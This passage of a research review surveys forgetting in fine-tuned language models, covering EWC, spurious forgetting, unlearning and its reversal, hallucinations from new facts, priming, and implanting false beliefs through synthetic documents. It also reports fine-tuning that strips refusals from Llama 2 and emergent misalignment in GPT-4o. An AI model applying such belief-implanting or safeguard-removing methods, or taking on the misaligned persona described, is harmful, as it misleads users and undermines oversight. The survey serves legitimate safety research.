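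RL tends towards the first version because it starts from answers the model already gives and raises the probability of the right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process ends at the closest fully correct solution, under simplifying assumptions that real networks don't generally meet. Their proof concerns reverse KL, but their law uses forward KL. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) helps to connect the two by showing that, at a given success rate, raising the probabilities of all the right answers by the same factor also minimises forward KL. It then assumes the law in order to link this result to forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about demonstrations without relying on the law. It shows that in a simple one-token classifier, learning a teacher's style can shift the boundary between categories and make old answers wrong, even when every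 demonstration is correct.

### Distance in weights and elastic weight consolidation

How far the weights move only weakly predicts how much a model forgets. In the toy task, the total size of the weight changes accounted for only about a third of the variation in forgetting. Some networks changed a lot and forgot little, and others did the opposite. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a high learning rate, which moves the weights further, caused no significant forgetting when the training mix included pretraining text. These results are a problem for any remedy that works only by keeping weights near their old values.

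The classic remedy of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at DeepMind. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2} \left( F_1 \Delta_1^2 + F_2 \Delta_2^2 + \dots \right)$$

The sum runs over all the weights, and $\Delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved from its value after the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards that value. The spring's stiffness is $F_i$, the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's outputs on the old task are to that weight. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

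They tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Plain training quickly lost the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task better but left the network unable to learn the second one properly, while EWC's unequal penalties allowed both. On a sequence of ten Atari games, with a maximum total score of 10, plain training never scored above 1 because the network retained only one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on small image tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

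EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it can penalize a harmless update more than a harmful one. In the two-weight store from the previous section, the Halden answer had to rise by 3 and the Orrin answer had to stay the same. The Orrin key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and with a squared-error loss the Fisher values are the squares of its entries, 0.36 and 0.64. The plain update $(3, 0)$ changes the Orrin answer by 1.8 and has a penalty of $0.36 \times 9 = 3.24$, leaving out the factor $\lambda/2$. The update $(3, -2.25)$ doesn't change the Orrin answer, but its penalty is $3.24 + 0.64 \times 5.06 = 6.48$. The penalty is twice as large for the harmless update because EWC doesn't account for the two changes cancelling out.

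In this store, EWC can only shrink the plain update. With $\lambda = 1$, the Halden answer stops at about 4.2 instead of 5, and the Orrin answer still moves by 1.3. EWC helps more when the new task can use weights that matter little to the old one, as happened in the early layers of Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network when the tasks were very different.

For small updates, the full Fisher matrix, which includes terms for pairs of weights, would give a good estimate of the KL divergence on the *old* task. EWC keeps only the terms for single weights. This may be one reason the Fisher-weighted distance in the table, which is close to what EWC penalises, reached only 0.58.

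### Challenges to the law

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why divergence on a new task should damage old ones. The overlap rule partly explains this. Interference is the error times the overlap. The KL on the new task roughly reflects how much the answers had to change, which corresponds to the error, but it doesn't measure the overlap. In ParityMNIST the two tasks were always digits and clothing, so their overlap may not have varied much. With other pairs of tasks, the same KL could come with more or less forgetting.

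Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make a related objection. They show that the loss on an old task can't exceed a limit set by the KL on *that* task:

$$|\text{change in score}| \le B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL per token. The limit is very loose: with answers of up to 1,000 tokens and scores from 0 to 1, ruling out a loss of more than 0.1 requires an average KL of at most 0.00002. Still, it supports their argument that KL on the new task is a safe substitute only when the new and old tasks are similar.

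They trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on five recent tasks in turn: medical images, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the average accuracy on each task right after training on it and again after training on all five.

| Method | Straight after training | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
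| GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |

The RL methods GRPO and GSPO caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but far more than the nearly flat curves in *RL's Razor* would suggest. In that paper, Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without a KL penalty and claimed that RL stays close to the original model by itself. Luo and colleagues mistakenly credit the paper with the view that a KL penalty protects old skills. The penalty was associated with less forgetting in this table, but across three model sizes it limited new learning without reliably improving the final scores.

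The same paper has the best evidence for restricting weight changes. Its method, CPO, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This raised final accuracy to 67.3%, with almost no loss of new learning. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO. Limiting changes to the right weights can therefore clearly help, even though the total distance the weights move may predict little.

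In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) used the same Qwen 2.5 3B model and science questions from the same collection, and found that RL preserved more earlier ability than supervised fine-tuning even though its KL was larger. This seems to contradict the law, but it isn't a direct test, because the law is about KL on the new task. They measured KL on the old tasks, and their RL runs began from the supervised model instead of the original. The result does show that a model can move further from the original on old prompts and still answer more of them correctly, since KL measures how much the answers change, whether or not the change is harmful.

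*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) reports two training runs that drifted almost equally but forgot different amounts. Both trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics. The first, an aggressive supervised run, kept 82.6% of the original score on two other benchmarks. In the second, a new student model wrote partial answers, the damaged model from the first run continued them, and the student learned from the continuations. The student kept 95.2%. The drift scores were 0.01093 and 0.01092. However, this score compares the words in the models' partial answers, not the probabilities that KL compares, so the result is a good reason to distrust the score but doesn't test the KL law.

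A result from Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the oracle experiment. They had each original model answer the training questions, then used only the correct answers for supervised fine-tuning. In theory, those answers follow the fully correct distribution closest to the original, like the oracle answers in ParityMNIST. Yet these models forgot much more than the RL models did for a similar gain on the new task. A limited set of examples and a high learning rate may have carried the models well past the distribution they were supposed to learn. The law could still hold in that case, because it concerns the KL of the finished model. But choosing training answers close to the original isn't enough to keep that KL low.

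The order of the training examples also affects forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning twice with the same settings, once in the order the RL model had produced them and once shuffled. For every test question, they compared the model's final accuracy with its best accuracy at any earlier checkpoint. A Llama model with 3 billion weights, trained on coding, ended 12.4 points below its best with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled one. The original order led to more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. Shen and colleagues measured losses within the subject being trained, not in unrelated abilities, and didn't relate them to KL.

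Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, approach the question through theory. They model a language model as a mixture that produces old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour otherwise. If the two never produce the same output, the loss from training on new data alone is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_{\text{new}})$$

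where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the new data and $q_{\text{new}}$ the model's version of it. The first term is 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.1 and zero when it is zero. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by making the old behaviour rarer, even if the model's version of that behaviour is perfect. An RL-style objective, which minimises the KL from the model to a target mixture, keeps the old behaviour at its share in the target.

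The contrast comes partly from the setup, because the RL target includes the old behaviour from the start and the supervised data doesn't. The theory also leaves out prompts. A real model can distinguish a question about Halden from one about a river, so learning to answer the first needn't make its existing answers to the second less likely. This work also uses the term "forward KL" for the gap between the training data and the model, whereas the forgetting law concerns the gap between the original model and the fine-tuned one.

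Unlike these studies, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the law on new facts. They compared KL on the training text with declines in instruction following and mathematics for two models. With the invented news, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54, in the direction the law predicts. With biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, so any value between about −0.8 and 0.8 is compatible with no relationship.

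New facts also differ from the skills that Shenfeld and colleagues taught. RL that scores answers as right or wrong can only work if the model sometimes answers correctly, and a model that was never trained on Tomas Reyes's appointment will almost never name him. Correcting the fact also requires a large divergence from the original model. If the update has to lower the probability of naming Maria Lund from 0.98 to 0.05, the forward KL on that question will be at least 2.8, whatever the training method. The engineer can then keep the model close to the original only by not changing other answers more than the new fact requires.

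## Is forgotten knowledge erased or only hidden?

When a fine-tuned model can no longer answer a question it used to get right, the fact may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there but the model no longer produces it for that kind of question. The test score is the same in both cases, and resetting weights, as Ye and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish them. A better test would use only the fine-tuned model and never show it the missing answer.

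### Retraining on half of the old questions

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built such a test using invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They first trained a language model from random weights on biographies of 100,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned it to answer direct questions about people from the biographies (the old task). Finally, they fine-tuned it on the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people (the new task).

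Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the second round. By then the model had trained on only 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions, none of them about the people in the old task.

Zheng and colleagues then trained the damaged model on half of the old questions, for a single pass, and tested it on the other half. Models taken from the first 150 steps of the new task scored nearly 100%, and the model from the end of the task, after 25 passes through the new questions, still scored about 96%. If the facts had been erased, the scores should have stayed close to zero, because learning one invented person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's.

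The drop is in the probability the model gave to the first token of the right answer, while the recovery counts only fully correct answers. The second measure is stricter, so the mismatch doesn't exaggerate the recovery. By that measure, the model answered 11% of the old questions correctly at the end of the new task without retraining.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the model kept nearly all of its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question.

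The weight store from earlier sections can show how so many answers might fail together and recover together. Suppose every question's key has a 1 in a position shared by all questions, which represents the question format, and a 1 in a position unique to that question. Each answer is the shared weight plus the question's own weight. The shared weight starts at 0, and the questions' own weights are 5 for Halden and 2 for Orrin. If later training pushes the shared weight to −3, the Halden answer falls from 5 to 2 and the Orrin answer from 2 to −1. Every old answer is now 3 too low, although no question's own weight has changed.

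When the model is retrained on nine other old questions, all nine push the shared weight up, but only one question pushes up each own weight. The shared weight therefore rises by 2.7 and each own weight by 0.3, which together correct the nine answers. The rise in the shared weight also brings the Orrin answer, which was not among the nine, from −1 to 1.7, close to its original 2. If the later training had instead wiped out Orrin's own weight, retraining on the other nine questions could not have restored it.

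### What the angles show

To see where the damage happened, Zheng and colleagues compared the weight changes from different stages of training. For each weight matrix, they found the directions in which each stage had changed the matrix's output, then measured the angle between one stage's directions and another's. An angle near zero means the two stages changed the output along nearly the same directions, while an angle near 90 degrees means they had almost no directions in common.

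The first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights in nearly the same directions as fine-tuning on the old task had. Later steps changed them in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, those nearest the input. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first steps undo the old task alignment and that the model learns the new facts in the later ones.

The angles alone can't establish this, because moving forwards or backwards along the same line gives an angle of zero. The conclusion also depends on the loss measurements. At the start of training on the new task, the steps that reduced the loss on that task sharply increased the loss on the old one.

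### Freezing the bottom layers

If the problem starts in the bottom layers, freezing them should help. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after the new task. For each method, it uses the best version that still learned at least 99% of the new answers.

| Method | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Blocking the direction of the early steps | 13.3 | 99.9 |
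| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Rehearsing old questions that the model made up | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Training on 20% of the old questions as well | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Training on 50% of the old questions as well | 80.6 | 99.9 |

The frozen part included the input embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and training stopped once accuracy on the new task passed 99%. Freezing did much better than the other methods that need no old data. But the model still failed more than half of the old questions, even though at least 96% of the answers were recoverable after plain fine-tuning. The model could answer far more of the old questions when a fifth of them were replayed.

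Zheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network of linear layers, that freezing layers lowers an upper limit on how far the outputs can drift. They acknowledge that freezing the top layers would have a similar effect in this network if every layer changed in the same way, so the case for freezing the bottom layers in particular depends on the angle measurements.

On real tasks the results were mixed. The task closest to the Halden case was ten rounds of factual edits to Llama 3 8B. With plain fine-tuning, 62.5% of the edits held at the end. Freezing only the bottom layer, and only after the first round, raised this to 70.9%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51.5%. Freezing more layers worked better when the model had little new to learn. In one test, training on ten examples made Llama 2 7B Chat comply with 99.8% of harmful requests, compared with about 1% when six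 layers were frozen.

The learning rate could matter far more than freezing. Llama 3 8B's average score on five general tests fell from 68.9 to 64.2 after training on mathematics problems, but only to 66.1 when one layer was frozen. With no freezing and a learning rate four times as high, it fell to 22.7.

### How far the synthetic result carries

The invented facts make the test clean, but they differ from ordinary knowledge in two ways. The model had learned practically all of them, while ordinary knowledge includes facts a model has barely learned, which may be easier to erase. The invented facts were also almost all independent of one another. Real facts are related, so a model retrained on half of them could guess some of the rest.

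Forgetting of this kind also depends on the size of the new task. Zheng and colleagues saw little of it with only 20 or 200 new people per task, so a single update such as the one about Halden probably wouldn't cause it. But the effect reappeared when they used other learning rates, another optimizer, or questions about two facts at once.

They saw signs of it in real models as well. When Llama 3 8B learned eight tasks in a row, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rose again while it was training on something else. The Llama 2 model that had stopped refusing harmful requests went back to refusing about 99% of them after training on ten refusals. The second case is weaker evidence, since ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

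The earlier paper *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to count certain letters in a string, mostly *a*. It was then fine-tuned to count *b* on strings that contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get these right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

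After this training, the model did badly at counting *a*s. But when Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the old ability came back and the new one deteriorated. A simple classifier could also still read the number of *a*s from the model's internal states. However, when the fine-tuning learning rate was ten times higher and the old ability was only loosely relevant to the new task, those states held less information about the count. Under some settings, fine-tuning can therefore damage the old ability rather than only hide it.

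Their test on more natural text showed a smaller effect. They took models that could write children's stories with plot twists and fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. Two of the six resulting models put twists in 12% of their stories, the same as a control model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the two models rose to 56% and 44%, and the control rose to 31%.

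Jain and colleagues mention a study from the same year in which Kotha and others also claimed that fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's underlying capabilities.

### When the aim is to remove knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as private details, copyrighted text or information that could help someone carry out an attack. It fails if the knowledge is only hidden. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports that Lynch and others took a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books and got information about the books back out of it in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions.

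Deeb and Roger used a held-out test like that of Zheng and colleagues. They chose facts that give few clues to one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them in Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. They tried three methods on facts from pretraining, at strengths that left other knowledge largely unharmed. In every case, accuracy on the held-out facts returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Even when they strengthened one method until accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the removed knowledge.

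Two checks of the test used invented birthdays. In the first, a model that had never seen the birthdays trained on four fifths of them and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The training therefore taught it almost nothing about the birthdays it hadn't seen. In the second, a model learned the birthdays with the upper half of its layers frozen. The lower half was then frozen, and unlearning changed only the upper half. The birthdays had to be still in the weights, because the layers that had learned them could no longer change. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the chosen birthdays to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

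If accuracy returns, that is thus strong evidence that the method only hid the facts. Its absence is weaker evidence that the facts were erased because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, and then training on some facts wouldn't uncover the others.

Facts that a model had learned by fine-tuning were easier to remove. With two of the three methods, accuracy on the invented birthdays after retraining was less than 35% of the original model's, which is probably close to guessing. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, fine-tuned knowledge was also lost much faster under unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. Research that relies on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is. The difference is also a problem for the Halden update, because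 Tomas Reyes's appointment, which the model learned by fine-tuning, may be easier to remove than Maria Lund's, which it learned in pretraining.

### Return after harmless training

Removed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that unlearned a set of news articles and then received ordinary instruction training. Its score on questions about the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1, although the instruction data is unlikely to have contained the articles. Its score on news it was supposed to retain rose by only about two points, so a general improvement in answering questions probably explains only part of the increase.

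*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing unlearning methods on facts about celebrities in Llama 3.2 3B. Retraining on a tenth of the removed facts brought back between 18% and 68% of the others, depending on the method. Training on 1,000 unrelated instructions brought back 14–33%. The lower figures may be only weak evidence that knowledge survived, because unlearning stopped when accuracy had fallen to 33%, the level of random choice, and the retests seem to have covered only facts that the model then got wrong. Any disturbance would turn some of those answers right by luck. The evidence was clearer in Qwen 2.5 3B, where the unrelated training brought back 64% of the facts removed by one of the six methods.

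Yang and colleagues also examined how the methods had changed the models internally, by estimating how much each neuron's activity raised or lowered the probability of a removed answer. They found mostly that neurons other than those supporting the old answers had begun to make those answers less likely. If unlearning had erased the facts, the supporting neurons should have lost their influence instead. Later training can weaken this suppression, so the old answer can return.

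*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also reports that small changes near a model's output can ruin its test scores while its internal features stay intact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies small networks whose stored concepts can be read from their weights. It finds that training on unrelated material consistently moved the weights back along the path the erasure had taken, which random drift wouldn't do.

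Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation that resembles the shared weight in the small example. A model's internal states for the removed facts vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many facts have in common. Unlearning changes the states most along these directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that retraining undoes along a given direction is about

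$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much the internal states vary along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time retraining has undone 90% of the change along the first, it has undone only about 2% along the second.

### Methods that resist the return

Unlearning should therefore last longer if it works along the minor directions, which are more specific to single facts. Xiao and colleagues added two filters to two existing methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. RMU scrambles the model's internal states on the text to be forgotten, and MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original values. One filter, from earlier work, removes the dominant directions from the gradient, and their own removes them from the loss. They ran Deeb and Roger's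 test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the results for the dates of twentieth-century events, along with MMLU scores for general knowledge.

| Method | Dates after unlearning | Dates after retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU with both filters | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| MLP Breaking with both filters | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

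With both filters, hardly any of the dates came back, and MLP Breaking removed little general knowledge. On questions about cyberattacks and dangerous biology, the scores after retraining were 55.8% and 58.8% without the filters, 37.4% and 39.4% with only the earlier filter, and 31.6% and 26.4% with both. Most of the reduction therefore came from the earlier filter.

This is the best evidence that unlearning can remove knowledge, but it has the limitation that Deeb and Roger described. A method that acts on each fact separately would pass their test whether it deleted the facts or masked them. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test whether clever prompts, or storing the weights with fewer bits, would recover the dates.

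In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) set to zero the weights that receive input mainly on the content to be removed. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that reaches it, as in the overlap rule, so later training on other content will barely move these weights and the change should last.

One study compared a pruning method with RMU on facts about invented authors in Llama 3.2 3B, scoring how much of the removed text each model could still produce. It then retrained the models on a mix of removed and retained facts. A reference model that had never trained on the removed facts rose only from 0.06 to 0.08, so the retraining taught very little. The RMU model rose from 0.05 to 0.76, and the pruned model from 0.09 to 0.20. Across the methods tested, how far the weights had moved was a poor predictor of how much knowledge returned. It mattered more whether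 the change fell on weights that served the removed facts and spared those that served the rest.

On questions about cyberattacks, the pruning lowered the accuracy of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights from 58.3% to 42.9%, and retraining on other material didn't raise it again. But 42.9% is still well above guessing, so much of the knowledge had stayed. The pruning also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8%. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) slows the return of unlearned knowledge by training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining avoids the problem altogether.

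Without such measures, fine-tuning can damage knowledge an engineer wants to keep and fail to erase knowledge they want removed. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, plain RMU lowered the model's general-knowledge score by eight points, and retraining then restored its score on the dates to within about four points of the original. The Halden engineer faces a milder version of this risk. A model that now names Tomas Reyes as chief executive may still have Maria Lund stored in its weights as the answer, and later training on something else could bring that answer back.

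## What does fine-tuning teach that was not intended?

A model can learn more from its training examples than is written in them. Training on new facts can make it answer other questions wrongly, or mention a new fact where it doesn't belong. Training on a narrow task can change how it behaves in unrelated conversations.

### New facts and false answers

By 2023, several researchers suspected that teaching a model new facts also teaches it to hallucinate (present false statements as fact), because the training rewards answers that nothing in the model supports. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

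They first sorted the facts by how well the model knew them. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting its most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. A fact was highly known if the most probable answer was right all ten times, maybe known if it was right only some of the time, and weakly known if only random samples were right. If all 170 answers were wrong, the fact was unknown. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model gave answers such as Louisiana and Texas but never Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

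They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained the model for up to 50 passes. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it knew before. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no harm, since leaving them out gave almost the same score. After it, accuracy fell as the model learned them. A straight-line fit describes the pattern well (R² of 0.86):

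$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end. The fit for seven kinds of fact absent from the training set had the same form, with smaller effects of 3.2 for $k$ and −3.0 for $u$. Learning unfamiliar facts of one kind, such as where places are, can therefore make a model slightly worse at recalling another kind, such as who founded a company.

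The damage was much larger when the training set contained only unknown facts. Accuracy on highly known facts then fell from 95.6% at the best checkpoint to 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained on maybe-known facts lost less than one percentage point over the same period.

Gekhman and colleagues propose stopping training early, leaving out the unknown facts, or replacing their answers with "I don't know". When they replaced the answers, accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% to the end of training. None of these remedies helps the Halden engineer much, who is training the model because it doesn't know about Tomas Reyes. Stopping early may not be safe either, because Ye and colleagues saw clear damage after a single pass over unknown facts, even though the model hadn't learned most of them.

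Training on familiar material also has side effects. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on facts it partly knew, then sorted all the facts again by how well the model knew them. About 21% of the "highly known" facts had dropped to a lower group, and about 3% of the "unknown" facts had risen to "maybe known" or better. Some of this movement is noise, because facts also change groups when the same model is tested twice.

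The kind of new fact may matter more than the number of new facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They made some of these people known to Qwen2.5-1.5B through further pretraining and left others unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four kinds of fact and tested it on known people who were not in the fine-tuning data.

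When every fact of one kind was unknown to the model, such as every subject of study, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other three kinds and on real questions from Wikidata also fell, but by less. Dang and colleagues then made only some facts of one kind unknown. When they kept the known facts of that kind in the training set, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts made up most of that kind. When they removed the known facts, accuracy dropped steeply even if they added only a few unknown ones. An engineer creates this second situation by training a model on new chief executives without including any it already knows.

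Dang and colleagues traced the errors to attention. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer, and presumably relied more on the wording around the name. Errors also spread mainly to questions with similar wording, whether or not they had a similar meaning. Training on a small number of known facts near the end restored the attention and much of the accuracy. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the known facts could have restored attention and accuracy separately. This remedy lets the engineer keep the new fact in the training set and add facts about chief executives the model already knows.

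### Facts that turn up in the wrong place

A model can also misapply a new fact when answering other questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one text per experiment. One text, a fantasy about hurricanes, ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on it then said that polluted water is often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion", and gave the same colour for sand and human skin.

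Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measure it by dividing the probability of the key word after training by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. This score can exaggerate the practical effect, because a word that goes from one in a million to one in a thousand scores 1,000 and still hardly ever appears. In the vermilion answers, though, priming was strong enough to change what the model wrote. It was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as jobs or countries.

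The best predictor of priming was how surprising the key word was in its text before training. Priming was common when the model gave the word a probability below about one in a thousand, and rare above that. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. The overlap rule roughly predicts this, since a surprising word produces a large error and questions about colours resemble one another. But the rule also suggests that priming should grow as the model memorises the text. This happened in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

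"Tomas Reyes" is an improbable way to complete a sentence about Halden's chief executive, so the name may well leak into answers about other companies. Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce this problem. The first is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the surprising word. For example, a report could say that Halden's board considered its finance director, Tomas Reyes, before saying that the board appointed him. This cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models. The second is to discard the largest 8% of the weight updates, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% while the model still learned the text. This result is consistent with Ye and colleagues' experiment, in which resetting the most-changed weights improved factual recall.

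After fine-tuning, a model can also fail to apply a new fact to questions that the fact should answer. Suppose the training text says "The chief executive of Halden Foods is Tomas Reyes". The model may then answer "Who runs Halden Foods?" correctly but fail when asked which company Tomas Reyes runs. Berglund and others named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. It happens largely because training raises the probability of "Tomas Reyes" after a mention of Halden, but no term in the loss concerns the probability of "Halden" after a mention of Reyes. Training on this sentence may therefore change the model's answers about other companies' chief executives and still not teach it which company Reyes runs.

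### Many documents for one fact

The results so far come mostly from short questions or single texts. Models absorb a fact much better from a large and varied set of documents that take it for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) tested this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, with false facts, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They wrote several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, and a language model turned these into news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time, using 40,000 of the documents.

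The trained models applied the fact as well as repeating it. When asked to write software for a smart oven, or to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, they used the higher temperature. They mostly kept to it when told that their training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference. Two rival methods did worse. Stating the fact in a persuasive prompt worked only until someone challenged it, and AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method, often changed one consequence of a fact but not the others. Training on varied documents carried over better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

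Plausibility limited how well a false fact could be implanted. A model trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law in physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell true statements from implanted false ones by the model's internal states. The classifiers detected most of the implanted facts, but missed all the false events dated after the model's pretraining and three of the five dated before it.

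The Halden update is a plausible recent event, the kind that worked best. But the results for events after pretraining are less impressive than they look, because the model already leaned towards many of the false versions before fine-tuning. In many of these, a surprising event had not happened. Events from before the end of pretraining are a better test, because the model had to give up something it had read, as it would have to give up Maria Lund.

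This method has its own form of leakage. In early versions, the models brought up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by starting every document with a tag, which the model saw but didn't learn to produce, and by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Including those pages, it takes about 80,000 training texts to implant a firmly held fact.

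*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model is trained on documents about many facts, each preceded by a statement of its fact, so that it learns to believe whatever facts the prompt lists. This needs only 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary version in the same study. It worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the model abandoned the beliefs when a user pushed back over several turns. That might be good enough for the news about Reyes, since few users will argue about who runs Halden.

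### Emergent misalignment

Unintended learning can also change a model's behaviour. Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests, where the code had security holes that no comment pointed out. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code. According to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that a judge model rated them harmful but coherent. With the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Models trained this way have endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Training on secure code didn't have this effect.

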